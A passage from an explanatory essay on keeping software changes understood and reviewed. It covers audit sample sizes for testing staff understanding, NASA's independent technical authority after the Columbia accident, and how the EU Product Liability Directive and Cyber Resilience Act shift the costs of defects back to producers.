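| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

These numbers assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they noticed only half the failures, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 for the first row. Even if all 17 audits passed, the true failure rate could still be about 16%. In a laboratory with 1,000 contributions a quarter, 17 random audits would also have a 98% chance of missing any particular contribution. Random audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single dangerous change, so Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose work that looks risky.

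They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time staff spend training the auditors and giving them access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit. At the same rate, 90 audits would take roughly two people a full year. The estimate also leaves out the delay to a release after a failure, which may be the largest burden.

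Nobody has tested the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. Their pilot wouldn't include binding pauses, and if it found few gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps. They cite some indirect support for the idea from a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

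Competition could easily weaken the audits. A laboratory could choose lenient auditors, reduce their number or turn failures into conditional passes when a release was close. Auditors who rely on the laboratory for income or access may not want to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be outside rules that bind all competing laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

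An ordinary software company could try a much smaller version, in which an engineer from another team picks one recent change a week and asks its author to explain it for half an hour. At the shop, asking what happens when the provider's reply gets lost would probably have been enough.

### Someone who can refuse

An auditor or reviewer who finds a problem also needs the power to act on it. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, accident investigators recommended that NASA give this power to an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, approve or reject every exception to them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

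NASA first gave the role to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists with authority over particular technical fields. It later moved to separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose funding comes from outside the projects they oversee. If they disagree with a project's managers, the dispute can go up to NASA's administrator.

The launch of Discovery in July 2006 tested how much power this gave them. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the launch because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the Shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

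NASA's technical authorities therefore couldn't stop a launch that the administrator wanted. But their objection reached him, unlike the engineers' warning before Challenger's launch, and he openly accepted the risk.

The Shuttle's later record is weak evidence about whether the reform made flights safer. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but there would have been about a 68% chance of that even if the risk had stayed at two losses in 113 flights.

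A software company could give a small central team control over the tier definitions and exceptions to them, with a budget that product managers can't cut. The company would have to pay the team's salaries and accept delays. Such a team gets the blame for an outage but no credit for a feature that ships on time, so it may refuse too much. Its members may also lose touch with the code they judge.

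Managers could keep the team but make it powerless by leaving it too few people to do its checks or by expecting it to approve every exception. One NASA manager similarly kept waiving a launch constraint before the Challenger disaster. Telling the company's board how many exceptions the team approves would at least make such a habit visible.

### Making the producer pay

These remedies work only if a company wants them to, and it may not if other people bear most of the cost of its failures. In the earlier break-even example, skipping a $100 review made sense if fewer than one unread change in 50,000 caused a $5 million failure. Suppose customers bear $4 million of that loss and the company only $1 million. Skipping review then saves the company money if fewer than one unread change in 10,000 causes a failure, a rate five times as high. If customers could recover their $4 million from the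 company, its threshold would return to one in 50,000.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) moves some of these costs back to producers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Companies are also liable for defects that their own later updates introduce, which matters for a product that changes every day.

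A company can't escape liability for a defective product just by showing that somebody reviewed the code, so an approval without comments offers no protection. If a court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence and the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The loss from the shop's double charge is purely financial, so its customers would have to rely on other rules, such as contract or payment law. Businesses could not use the directive to recover sales lost during an outage either. It therefore gives makers of medical devices or cars a much stronger reason to review code than it gives makers of accounting software.

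The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies even if no one has been hurt. It covers the security of connected devices and of software sold as a product, but not most services that run only on the web. Manufacturers must assess security risks, test and review their products regularly, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. From 11 September 2026, they must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

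The act does not require a person to read every change, so a manufacturer could automate much of the review. But a company that has to repair its product for five years has more reason to keep people who understand it. Under cost pressure, it might instead produce the required documents and change little else.

Both laws are too new for anyone to know whether they improve software. Liability is also a weak deterrent for a small supplier that would go bankrupt before it paid, and insurance can weaken the deterrent for a large one. Claims may arrive long after the manager who cut review has left. An insurer has more reason to consider future claims because it will have to pay them. It could charge less to companies that review a sample of their unread changes and can show the results.
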